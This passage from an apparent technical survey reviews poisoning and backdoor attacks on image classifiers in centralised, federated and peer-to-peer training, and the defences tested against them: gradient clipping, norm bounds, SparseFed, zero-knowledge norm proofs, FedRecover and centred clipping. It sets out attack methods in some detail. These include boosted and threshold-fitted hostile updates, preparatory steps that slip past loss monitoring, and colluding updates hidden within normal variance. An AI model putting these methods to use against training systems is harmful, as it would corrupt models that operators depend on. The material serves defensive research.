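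A CIFAR-10 classifier started at 83.38% accuracy after 40 passes through clean data. With gradients clipped at a norm of 10, one ordinary poisoned batch cut this to 72.07%. The new attack began with 1,000 small-gradient updates, which left accuracy at 82.09%, so an operator monitoring it would have seen little wrong. A single batch of clean data then cut accuracy to 27.66%, because the earlier updates had moved the model to a point where a normal training step did severe damage.

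Pang and colleagues repeated this with different thresholds, measuring the gradient by either its usual norm or the size of its largest entry. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy after the final batch for the most heavily scaled single poisoned batch and for two strengths of preparation.

| Accuracy after the final batch (%) | No clipping | Threshold 10 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
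| **Usual norm** | | | | |
| Single poisoned batch | 10.18 | 72.07 | 83.14 | 83.66 |
| Moderate preparation, clean batch | 21.73 | 27.66 | 69.54 | 80.98 |
| Strongest preparation, clean batch | 11.17 | 21.17 | 61.87 | 76.55 |
| **Largest entry** | | | | |
| Single poisoned batch | 10.18 | 10.18 | 42.49 | 82.95 |
| Moderate preparation, clean batch | 21.73 | 21.73 | 38.37 | 74.78 |
| Strongest preparation, clean batch | 11.17 | 11.17 | 21.17 | 64.31 |

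Clipping the L2 norm at 1 almost completely stopped the single poisoned batch, but preparation still lowered the model's score by 14 to 22 points. Only a threshold of 0.1 came close to stopping the moderate version. Limiting the gradient's largest entry to the same threshold protected less because it is a much looser limit. In this network of about 11 million parameters, a gradient with no entry above 0.1 can still have an L2 norm of over 300.

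Training longer on clean data helped against a single poisoned batch, but not against an attack with preparatory steps. After 100 clean passes instead of 40, a limit of 10 on the largest entry kept accuracy above 84% against the single batch. With preparation, accuracy fell as low as 14.23% even at a limit of 1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a limit of 0.1 kept accuracy at 98.28% against the single batch, but accuracy fell to 51.28% after only 200 preparatory steps.

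Someone who controls only data could do less than the attacker behind these numbers. The numbers come from the federated simulation, where the attacker altered gradients directly, could see the model at every step and knew its random seeds. Pang and colleagues also clipped after summing the clients' gradients, so one attacker among 100 clients could choose the direction of the whole step.

In the online simulation, the attacker could only make barely visible changes to images. Even without clipping, the final batch lowered accuracy from 81.16% to 70.13% in a typical strong case. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, compared with millions in a gradient. Still, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) showed in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that poisoned images can imitate harmful gradients well enough to reduce a classifier to guessing, with as little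 as 1% of the data poisoned. Their attacker could also respond to the model at every step, and sending gradients directly was still more effective overall.

### Why limiting each step is not enough

Over T clipped steps, the model can still move a distance of up to Tητ, where η is the learning rate and τ is the clipping threshold. At Pang and colleagues' learning rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 10, one step can move the model by at most 1 unit, but 1,000 steps can move it by up to 1,000. Momentum, which their runs used, can make both distances up to ten times longer. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 still allows 10 units of movement over 1,000 steps, ten times as far as a single step at a threshold of 10.

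Distance is only part of the problem, because the harm from a step also depends on where the model is. For a short step of length s, the change in loss is roughly

ΔL ≈ as + ½cs²

where a is the slope of the loss in the direction of the step and c is its curvature, or how quickly that slope changes. Clipping limits s but has no direct effect on a or c. Suppose s is 0.1, a is −0.5 and c is 1. The step lowers the loss by 0.045. If earlier updates have moved the model to a place where c is 500, the same step raises the loss by 2.45. The loss before the step can be the same in both places, so someone monitoring it would have no warning.

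The formula also suggests why very tight clipping helped. With s at 0.01, the step in the sharply curved region raises the loss by only 0.02. But the same threshold makes honest steps ten times shorter whenever the honest gradients exceed it. Pang and colleagues found that clipping slowed convergence, so an operator who wants this protection has to accept slower progress throughout training.

The preparation also makes recovery harder. A checkpoint saved just before the final batch would contain the same fragile model, so resuming from it with the same data would repeat the collapse. To remove the preparation, the operator would have to go back more than 1,000 steps, or at least four checkpoints in a run like *K2-Horizon*. Pang and colleagues measured only the sudden drop, not how long a model would take to recover.

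### Clipping against poisoned images

Clipping looks better in a later test where the attacker controls only the images. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, triggered the final batch as soon as the training loss crossed a monitoring threshold, which happened after only a few poisoned batches.

| Accuracy (%) | Start | After preparation | After the final batch |
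|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no clipping | 86.3 | 75.7 | 50.4 |
| CIFAR-10, clipping | 86.3 | 79.7 | 75.1 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers), no clipping | 94.6 | 85.4 | 70.4 |
| SVHN, clipping | 94.6 | 89.7 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), no clipping | 59.0 | 42.9 | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-100, clipping | 59.0 | 49.8 | 43.8 |

Clipping reduced the final drop on CIFAR-10 from 25.3 points to 4.6. Most of the remaining damage came from the preparatory batches, which caused drops of 6.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100 with clipping on. The clipped CIFAR-10 model crossed the monitoring threshold after three poisoned batches instead of one. Three batches is a very short attack compared with 1,000 steps, so these results don't show that clipping would withstand a patient attacker.

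Zhu and colleagues also trained each model on 100 batches of clean data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy slipped to 84.4% without clipping and stayed at 86.2% with it. They attribute the difference to clipping slowing the training, which can be an advantage for a model that is already good. Slower training would be more of a drawback for a model that still has much to learn.

Their own defence compares the current model's output on each example with that of an older copy. Poisoned examples tend to produce a bigger difference, and the system corrects them before training on them. Its final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.3%, about two points higher than with clipping, but it took roughly 13 times as long per batch. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) treats removing outlying gradients as a general defence against poisoning in both centralised and federated training. Removing a gradient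 also removes its direction, which clipping preserves, but the defender must first identify the gradient as an outlier.

### Proving a limit on the damage

Some work from 2025 and 2026 uses clipping to prove a limit on what any attack of a given size could achieve. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstract Gradient Training* that, without clipping, one arbitrary example can have an unlimited effect on a training step. They clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, so n added examples can change any entry of the summed gradient by at most nκ.

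With one poisoned example in each batch of 100, a clipping threshold κ of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the poison directly moves each parameter by at most 0.0001 per step, or 0.1 over 1,000 steps. The total shift can be larger because a shifted model also computes different gradients on its clean examples. Sosnin and colleagues therefore track a range of possible values for every parameter, updating it at each step, and then check whether any model within the final ranges would change its answer. This accounts for accumulated damage, which a clipping threshold alone does not. The ranges widen as training continues. A higher learning rate widens them faster, and larger batches keep them narrower.

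The guarantees can be useful on small problems. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a classifier for retinal scans, in batches of 6,000 images. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the model before fine-tuning until about 600 images per batch had wrong labels. This guarantee covers only wrong labels, and guarantees against completely arbitrary examples are weaker.

Adding noise allows a different kind of proof. When clipping limits each example's influence and noise hides what remains, adding or removing a few examples can only slightly change the probability of any outcome. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this to certify the robustness of models trained with DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its analysis guarantees higher accuracy under poisoning than an earlier analysis of the same training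 method, and it also covers backdoor attacks in which the attacker changes both the training data and the test input.

Even with these proofs, choosing a threshold is difficult. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) explains that the noise has to grow in proportion to the threshold, so a high threshold can make the model less accurate.

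Another way to get a guarantee, without clipping, is to split the data among many separate models and have them vote, so that each poisoned example can affect only one model. Sosnin and colleagues compared their method with published results for voting on MNIST with wrong labels. Voting gave stronger guarantees in every case, but it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while their own bounds took a few seconds.

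## Norm bounds on client updates in federated learning

An attacker who controls a federated client can set its update directly instead of influencing it through training examples. The main obstacle to planting a backdoor is then that the server averages the hostile update with those of dozens or hundreds of honest clients, which dilutes it. Attackers offset the dilution by scaling up the update before sending it. A norm bound prevents this, but researchers disagree about how much an attacker can still do without scaling.

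### Boosted updates

Suppose the server picks 30 clients with equal amounts of data and averages their updates. The attacker starts from the current shared model w and trains a backdoored model w*. If the hostile client sends the plain difference w* − w, only a thirtieth of it survives in the average. The client therefore sends

β(w* − w), with β = N / (ηn)

where N is the total number of examples in the round, n is the hostile client's share of them, and η is the server's learning rate, which scales the average. With 30 equal clients and η = 1, the boost factor β is 30. Averaging divides by 30 again, so the new shared model equals w* plus the honest clients' contributions. Sun and colleagues point out that these contributions are small once the model has nearly converged, so the shared model lands close to w*. Late in training is therefore a good time for this attack. Several hostile clients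 in the same round can also divide the boosted update among themselves.

Boosting makes an update conspicuously long. If w* is one unit from w, the boosted update has length 30, while an honest update might have length 1 or 2. The server could discard every update longer than a limit M. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows M and never exceeds it. Under that assumption, discarding and clipping have the same effect on the attack, so they studied clipping, with M as the threshold.

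With M = 3 and 30 clients, one hostile client can move the shared model by at most 0.1 per round. To get the most from this, the attacker uses projected gradient descent to stay within the limit during training. After each stretch of local training, the attacker moves the backdoored model back to within M/β of the shared one. Multiplying the difference between the two models by β then gives an update no longer than M. The backdoor has to grow over many rounds, while honest clients keep training the same model.

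### The 2019 experiments

Sun and colleagues tested this on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, treating each of its 3,383 writers as a client with about 100 images. In every round, 30 clients trained a small image classifier for five passes over their own data. The attack aimed to make the model classify 7s as 1s, but only the 7s written by certain people. Most tests used 30 such writers, with about 300 images in total. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled images of the same kind, so some of their training worked against the backdoor.

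The attack's success depended heavily on the share of hostile clients and declined as that share fell below 1%. At 3.3%, one hostile client appeared in every round, and at 0.33%, one appeared every ten rounds. The attack also weakened when the attacker targeted more writers, because the network had to learn more exceptions and more honest clients had examples that contradicted them.

With a hostile client in every round, Sun and colleagues compared norm limits of 3, 5 and 10. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so all three limits left nearly all honest updates unchanged. A limit of 3 stopped most of the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. The margin for error is small, since a limit of 3 allows a hostile update 1.5 times as long as an honest update of length 2, and a limit of 5 allows one 2.5 times as long. Sun and colleagues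 plotted accuracy on the main task and the backdoor for each round but gave no summary figures.

With the limit set to 5, they also tried adding a little random noise, at a level of 0.025, to every parameter. This weakened the backdoor further and reduced accuracy only slightly. They call the combination weak differential privacy because it follows the same steps as differential privacy but adds far too little noise to keep anyone's data private. They give no method for choosing the limit or the noise level, and the right values probably differ between models.

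The result for small shares of attackers is encouraging for very large systems. Sun and colleagues mention phone networks with ten million or more clients, from which the server might pick 100 to 1,000 per round. In a network of ten million, one per cent of clients is 100,000 phones. If an attacker controlled 1,000 phones and the server picked 100 clients at random each round, the attacker would take part in only about one round in a hundred. A norm bound would keep the model from moving far in that round, and honest clients would then have about 99 rounds to undo the change.

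Honest clients can undo a backdoor only if their data contradicts it. Sun and colleagues warned that their attack might not be the strongest possible, because an attacker could directly construct the most harmful update of length M, without boosting, or plan ahead across several rounds.

### Clipping combined with other defences

In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) ran similar tests with a harder task and more devices. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and gave each device five pictures from a single class, so honest updates differed widely. The attacker tried to make the model mislabel 500 chosen pictures. When 100 of the 10,000 devices were hostile and used a basic version of the attack, the choice of threshold mattered a great deal.

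| Clipping threshold | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 83.0% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 69.1% |

When hostile devices in the same round colluded by sending identical updates, the attack succeeded completely at a threshold of 5, which had looked like a good compromise against a weaker attack.

In response, Panda and colleagues also restricted which parameters can change. Their method, SparseFed, clips each device's update and averages the results. The server then applies only the k largest entries of the average and carries the rest over to the next round. The honest majority mostly determines which entries are largest. To change other parameters, an attacker has to make their entries large enough to enter the top k, which clipping makes difficult.

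Neither clipping nor keeping only the top k entries stopped the attack alone. Without clipping, the attackers enlarged their updates until they filled the top k, and the model mislabelled every picture they had chosen. Combining the two, with clipping at 3, stopped the attack.

Clipping also strengthened existing forms of robust aggregation. Bulyan, for example, uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then takes their trimmed mean. Against 100 hostile devices that did not collude, adding clipping to Bulyan cut the attack's success rate from 38.6% to 10.0%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.6%. With the trimmed mean in place of Bulyan, clipping cut the attack's success rate only from 100% to 71.6%, and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 77.4%.

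Collusion undermines Bulyan because its Krum step picks updates that lie close to others. Identical updates from colluding devices are at distance zero from each other, while updates from honest devices with different data can be far apart. The next table shows the attack's success when 2% to 3% of devices colluded, against defences that all include clipping. FEMNIST is a larger dataset related to EMNIST, with 63 classes of handwritten characters, and the attack on it again aimed to make the model classify 7s as 1s.

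| Attack success (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | FashionMNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6 | 81.4 | 100 | Training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2 | 81.8 | 100 | Training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6 | 23 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

SparseFed lowers accuracy even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the undefended model reached 90.0% accuracy and clipping alone reached 88.0%. SparseFed reached 87.0% when the server changed 50,000 of about seven million parameters per round, but only 79.8% when it changed 1,000. Noise lowered accuracy more than SparseFed did, to 70.5%, at about the level that had barely reduced it in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Noise may have done so much more harm here because CIFAR-10 is harder than recognising digits and honest updates agree less when each device has only five pictures.

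A fixed threshold also becomes looser as training goes on. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so honest updates shrink almost to nothing, but a hostile device can still send an update of the full permitted length. Panda and colleagues estimate that such an update can be hundreds of times longer than an honest one. They lowered the threshold in step with the learning rate, a simple form of adaptive threshold. In one test with colluding devices, this reduced the attack's success rate against both Bulyan and the trimmed mean from 100% to about 81%.

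### How small changes compound

Panda and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why clipping alone falls short. As with poisoned data, a shifted model also changes the honest gradients, so an early difference can keep growing. They bound the final distance between the attacked model and a clean one by

R = Λ(1 + dc)^Λ · ρ

where Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, d is the number of parameters, and c measures how strongly a shift in the model can change any one entry of the gradient. The last term, ρ, is the most the attackers can add in a round. If 2% of devices are hostile and the threshold is 5, Panda and colleagues set ρ to 0.02 × 5 = 0.1.

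Halving the threshold halves ρ and therefore R, but does not change the exponential term, which describes how the difference grows. If the server changes only k parameters per round, at most 2k replaces d in that term, although the bound then needs an extra allowance for the entries the server holds back. For a network with d = 7,000,000 parameters and k = 1,000, the replacement is at most 2,000.

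The formula is more useful for comparing defences than for providing guarantees. Panda and colleagues calculate c = ¼ for a single-layer network. With c = ¼, k = 1,000 and Λ = 10, the exponential term is about 10²⁷. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose, and they also measured the distance between the attacked and clean models directly. On CIFAR-10, that distance was less than half as large with SparseFed as with clipping alone.

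### Peers that clip each other's updates

Some federated systems have no server. Each participant, or peer, keeps its own version of the model, exchanges updates with a few neighbours and averages what it receives. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) simulated 60 peers, with an average of 12 neighbours each, training on EMNIST digits. The attackers took over well-connected peers, added a trigger pattern to half of their images and multiplied their updates by ten. Three hostile peers were enough to make the other peers' models misclassify nearly all images with the trigger, though the models still classified about 97% of ordinary images correctly.

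Syros and colleagues then tested clipping with six hostile peers. At a clipping norm of 0.05, the models never converged. At 0.25, clipping cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 40%, but accuracy fell sharply. Norms of 0.5 and 1 reduced accuracy less, but the attack's success rate climbed towards 100% as training continued. None of these norms gave both an accurate model and good protection. The trimmed mean slowed training and also failed to stop the attack.

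Part of the difficulty was that each peer clipped its own update to the same norm as everyone else's. If every update reaches that limit, a peer with 12 neighbours has only a thirteenth of the influence on its own model. Syros and colleagues instead tried a norm of 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for the peer's own. If every update again reaches its limit, the 12 neighbours together contribute 1.2 and the peer contributes 1, so a hostile neighbour has a tenth of the influence of the peer's own clean training. After 200 rounds, the attack's success rate was zero and accuracy was 96%.

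This is the best result for clipping in any of these backdoor tests, but it may not carry over to other systems. A central server usually has no update of its own to favour. Relying more on local training also gives up some of the benefit of collaborating, which would matter more to a peer whose data is scarce or unusual. Syros and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the two norms and adapted the attack to them.

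On CIFAR-10, the peers had to leave clipping off at first because their models needed about 50 rounds to become similar enough for averaging to help, and tight clipping could prevent this. Once they started clipping their neighbours' updates, this contained the backdoor within the 200 rounds of the experiment. Smaller thresholds again reduced accuracy more. The attacker controlled one peer in 30, poisoned only 0.5% of its images and did not boost its updates. The backdoor still succeeded when there was no defence, so a norm bound that only prevents boosting would not have stopped it.

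### One hostile client in twenty

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, make the most direct case against norm bounds. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 20 clients and assumed an attacker who knew the defence and its settings, and who saw all the honest updates in each round before sending anything. Against a norm bound, the hostile client simply trained on backdoored data and rescaled its update to exactly the permitted length.

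Fenaux and colleagues report that a single malicious client could defeat any norm threshold that still allowed useful training. The backdoor worked on 90.5% of triggered images with the bound in place, compared with 99.6% with no defence.

Their explanation depends on how far hostile updates lie from the average honest one. Clipping and robust aggregation limit large deviations but let small ones through. A second family of defences tries to remove a backdoor from the combined model, for example by training it further on clean data. This removes weak backdoors but not strong ones, because erasing a strong backdoor would also erase much of what the model has learned. An attacker who faces only one kind of defence can choose a deviation that gets past it. Against both, the deviation must be small enough to pass the first and large enough for the backdoor to survive the second, and there may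 be no such deviation.

For the second stage, Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data. They adapted an existing fine-tuning method in which the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. The high rates made gradients explode in federated models and ruined the models, so the researchers clipped gradients during fine-tuning as well.

The next table gives the smallest number of hostile clients, out of 20, that broke each defence, with and without fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues tested up to eight and counted a defence as broken when the backdoor worked on at least half of the triggered images. Where eight clients were not enough, the table shows results with eight. Median of means averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of those averages. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them to the median length and adds noise. Multi-Metrics scores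 each update by three measures of its distance from the others.

| Defence | Clients needed | Attack success | Accuracy | Clients needed with fine-tuning | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 83.5% | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
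| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

Fine-tuning alone also failed against a single client, with an attack success of 87.5%. Adding it to a norm bound raised the number of clients an attacker needed from one to four, still well short of the best combinations. Those combinations lost some accuracy, and calling them "unbroken" overstates the protection when the trigger still works in more than a third of cases, as it does with Multi-Metrics. The server also needs clean data of its own, which many federated systems lack.

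The attack on norm bounds needed only the threshold, which Sun and colleagues had already assumed the attacker knows. The result therefore doesn't depend on seeing every honest update in advance, which no real attacker does.

A more likely reason for the different results is the kind of backdoor. In the 2019 experiments, honest clients had correctly labelled 7s that contradicted the backdoor. If the trigger is an artificial pattern, such as a patch in the corner of a picture, no honest client has examples with the pattern and the right label, so their data doesn't counteract the backdoor. The share of hostile clients was also larger, at one in 20 instead of one in 30. Fenaux and colleagues give no threshold values, so it is unclear whether they tried a limit as tight, relative to honest updates, as the limit of 3 that worked on EMNIST.

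### Where norm bounds do well

The largest comparison of these defences found them more effective, at least against attackers who want to damage the model rather than plant a backdoor in it. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in 2,040 combinations of attack, defence and training conditions. It separated model poisoning, in which a client tampers with its update, from data poisoning, which in these tests included backdoors and attacks that combine poisoned data with boosting.

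| Average over the attacks (%) | Plain averaging | Norm clipping | Krum | Best of the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning, accuracy on MNIST | 62.4 | 77.9 | 58.4 | 92.0 |
| Model poisoning, accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 65.4 | 60.2 | 72.0 |
| Data poisoning, attack success on MNIST | 76.7 | 75.6 | 29.1 | 18.8 |

On MNIST, clipping was the third-best defence against model poisoning, ahead of Krum, Bulyan and the median. Three of the most damaging attacks were random noise, gradients with their signs reversed, and an optimised attack designed to evade Krum. Large updates make the first two more harmful, so it makes sense that limiting the updates' norm helps. Every defence was weaker when clients had different data, but clipping held up comparatively well. With one local step per round and unevenly distributed MNIST data, it kept accuracy at 61.8%, compared with 47.0% for plain averaging.

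Clipping was almost useless against data poisoning. It lowered the average only from 76.7% to 75.6%, although results varied considerably between attacks. Krum did far better in this benchmark than it did for Fenaux and colleagues, mainly because most of the benchmark's backdoor attacks were not designed to evade it. A good score against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker.

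FLTrust, which has the best figures in all three rows, also controls length, but more strictly. It again depends on clean data at the server, which computes its own update on a small clean dataset. The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own, gives more weight to those that point in a similar direction, and ignores any that point the opposite way. Clipping does not check direction, and its poor results against backdoors suggest that it needs to.

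Together, these tests support norm bounds as a low-overhead defence against a client that tries to wreck a model with large updates. The evidence that they help against backdoors is narrower, and comes from cases where hostile clients seldom took part, where honest clients' data contradicted the backdoor, or where peers gave extra weight to their own training.

### Checking the length of a hidden update

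Under secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of the clients' updates, so it cannot clip them individually. In a common version, every pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like random numbers, but the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together. The masking keeps each client's data private, but it also hides any update that an attacker has boosted.

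A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by letting a client convince the server that the norm of its update is at most M without revealing anything else about the update. The client first sends a commitment to each entry of its update, which hides the entry from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. The client then proves that the squares of the committed entries add up to no more than M².

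One way to do this is with a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies within a given interval. Suppose the update is (3, 4) and M is 6. The squares of the entries add up to 25, which is 11 below the limit of 36. The client proves that this difference can be written with four binary digits, 1011, without revealing them. Any number with four binary digits lies between 0 and 15, so the difference can't be negative and the update can't be too long. Real proofs need more digits, and must also show that the entries are small enough that a client can't cheat by causing overflow. Some commitments can be added together, which lets the server check that the masked updates match the ones in the clients' proofs.

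The server can reject an update that lacks a valid proof but cannot clip it, so honest clients have to clip their own updates before sending them. The proofs also take more work as the model grows. Sun and colleagues suggested Bulletproofs, an existing family of short range proofs, as a possible starting point. In 2025, Fenaux and colleagues described norm bounds as efficient to implement with zero-knowledge proofs, citing a 2023 system called RoFL.

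Norm bounds suit secure aggregation, an advantage that accuracy tables don't measure, because a client can prove the length of its update without reference to anyone else's. Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics all compare clients' updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent, and doing the comparisons under encryption would be much more complicated. SparseFed's selection of the largest entries and fine-tuning the model afterwards both need only the combined update. The norm bound with fine-tuning is therefore the most natural fit for hidden updates among the combinations that Fenaux and colleagues tested, although four hostile clients in 20 can break it.

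### Recovering after a successful attack

A norm bound doesn't remove a backdoor that is already in the model. Further training on honest clients' data may gradually overwrite a backdoor which that data contradicts, but a backdoor with an artificial trigger can remain after the attacker has left. Restoring an earlier checkpoint is also difficult, because an attacker who stays within the bound spreads the damage over many rounds and the server usually doesn't know when it began. If the attacker had instead used a single boosted update, the model from the round before would be clean.

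The safe option is to exclude the hostile clients and train a new model from scratch, which makes every remaining client repeat all its work. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, found a way to avoid most of this. Their server stores the shared model and every client's update from each round of the original training. After someone identifies the hostile clients, the server starts again from a fresh model and estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

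new update ≈ old update + H · (new model − old model)

Here the updates are gradients, and H is the curvature of that client's loss, which determines how its gradient changes as the model's parameters change. For example, suppose a model has one parameter. In some round of the original training, the parameter was 5 and the client's gradient was 4. In the same round of the new training, the parameter is 4.5. If the curvature is 2, the server estimates the new gradient as 4 + 2 × (4.5 − 5) = 3, without contacting the client.

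A large model has too many parameters for the server to compute H exactly. FedRecover approximates its effect with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that infers curvature from pairs of models and their gradients. If two models differ by 0.4 and their gradients differ by 0.8, the curvature is about 2.

Estimation errors can build up, so the server still asks clients for real updates during a warm-up at the start, at regular intervals after that, and in the last few rounds. It also asks for a real update whenever an entry of an estimate exceeds a size threshold. Clipping uses a threshold too, but it shrinks the large value, whereas here the server replaces it with the correct one. In a run of 1,000 rounds with 20 for warm-up, one in every 20 after that and five at the end, clients would compute updates in 73 rounds, plus any that the size check adds.

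Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on MNIST after 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor that worked every time. The server's only defence had been the trimmed mean. Full retraining and FedRecover both cut the backdoor's success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary digits, but FedRecover needed 88% less work from the clients. It also recovered an accurate model when the detection step had missed some hostile clients or wrongly excluded some honest ones.

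They also prove a limit on how far the recovered model can drift from a fully retrained one. If each estimated update is wrong by at most E, and the loss is bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least μ, the gap between the two models eventually falls to no more than

ηE / (1 − √(1 − ημ))

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and μ = 1, this is about twice E, however long the training lasts. The proof assumes plain averaging and perfect detection of hostile clients. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the evidence that FedRecover works for them comes from experiments.

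FedRecover reduces the load on clients but requires the server to store their updates. One update for a model of seven million parameters takes about 28 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, so 100 clients over 1,000 rounds would fill 2.8 terabytes. The server must also keep each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. An operator who hides individual updates and relies on norm proofs would therefore have to use fine-tuning or full retraining to recover from an attack.

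## Volunteer training with seven of sixteen peers malicious

In most federated systems, the server can't check whether a client computed its update honestly, because it never sees the client's data. When the training data is public, every participant has the whole dataset and can repeat anyone else's calculation. In 2022, Gorbunov and colleagues combined such checks with clipping in Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD), a protocol for small laboratories, companies and volunteers who pool their computers over the internet. In their main tests, seven of sixteen peers turned malicious partway through training, and the researchers tracked the model during the attack and as it recovered.

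### Clipping around a reference vector

BTARD limits the damage from each step with centred clipping. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced this rule, which limits how far each worker's gradient can lie from a reference vector v, instead of how long it can be. The reference is normally the combined gradient from the previous round. The server subtracts v from each worker's gradient, clips the difference to length τ, averages the clipped differences and adds the average to v:

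v ← v + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖)

It can then repeat the procedure from the new v. Suppose three workers send 0, 1 and 8, with τ = 2 and v starting at 0. The differences are 0, 1 and 8. Clipping turns them into 0, 1 and 2, which average 1, so v becomes 1. On the second pass the clipped differences are −1, 0 and 2, and v rises to 1.33. The third pass gives 1.44. The values approach 1.5, where the clipped differences are −1.5, −0.5 and 2 and cancel exactly. Another pass would then change nothing, so the final v solves the fixed-point equation

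Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖) = 0

With τ = 10, no difference in this example is long enough to clip, so the plain differences must cancel and the answer is the mean, 3. With τ = 0.5, the answer is the median, 1, because the differences to the workers at 0 and 8 are both clipped to length 0.5 and cancel, however far away those workers are. The same happens with vectors. When the threshold is very small, almost every difference is clipped to length τ, and only its direction matters. The directions balance at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

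Limiting each gradient's distance from a reference vector, rather than its length, allows a much tighter threshold. If honest gradients have length 10 but differ from one another by only about 1, a limit on length has to be at least 10 to leave them unchanged. A limit on distance from the reference can be about 1, which cuts an attacker's influence about tenfold.

Centred clipping can also avoid the slow recovery that ordinary clipping causes. If the honest gradients have all grown to 5 after an attack and τ is 1, centred clipping starting from v = 0 moves v to 1 on the first pass, 2 on the second and 5 on the fifth, so the model can take the full step. This works only if the server makes enough passes, because after one pass the result would be 1, as with ordinary clipping.

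The median is simpler and even less sensitive to huge values, but it can ignore honest workers whose data is rare. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST digits with sixteen workers and no attackers, making each class half as common as the one before. With the coordinate-wise or geometric median, accuracy stuck at about 75% because the model learned only the two most common classes, which made up that share of the data. Centred clipping didn't have this problem, and it takes much less computation than Krum when there are many workers. But their proof that centred clipping works covers at most 10% attackers, which means only one peer in sixteen.

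### Small pushes that add up

Attackers can also do harm without sending large updates. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed how colluding workers can keep their malicious updates within the normal variation between honest ones. The attackers compute honest updates on their own data and use them to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every parameter. They then all send μ + zσ, with z small enough that a few honest workers are probably further from the mean.

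With 24 attackers among 50 workers, for example, a majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest workers with values higher than theirs. Two is 4% of 50, and 4% of values in a normal distribution lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the attackers all submit a value z = 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, that value is likely to be the median.

Baruch and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that otherwise reached 59.6% accuracy. A fifth of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28% of its original value under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. Averaging did best because it diluted the attackers' shift with the other workers' updates.

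The best threshold depends on the attack, as a small example shows. Suppose nine honest peers send values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, which average 0, and seven attackers all send the same number. The table gives the combined value, which should be as close to 0 as possible.

| Attackers send | Mean | Centred clipping, τ = 10 | Centred clipping, τ = 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.2 |
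| 1,000 | 437.5 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 1.75 |

A tight threshold works better when the attackers send the huge value, because it limits each attacker's pull to τ, but worse when they send the small value, 1.2. That value is less than one standard deviation from the honest average, so clipping leaves the attackers' pull unchanged. It weakens the pull of the honest peers at −2 and −1.5, which would otherwise have moved the result back towards 0.

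The small push matters because the attackers can repeat it in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, on some problems, any rule that ignores which worker sent which gradient in the past leaves the model with an error that further training cannot remove. Such rules include the median, Krum and centred clipping from a fixed starting point. The minimum error grows with the attackers' share and with the noise in honest gradients.

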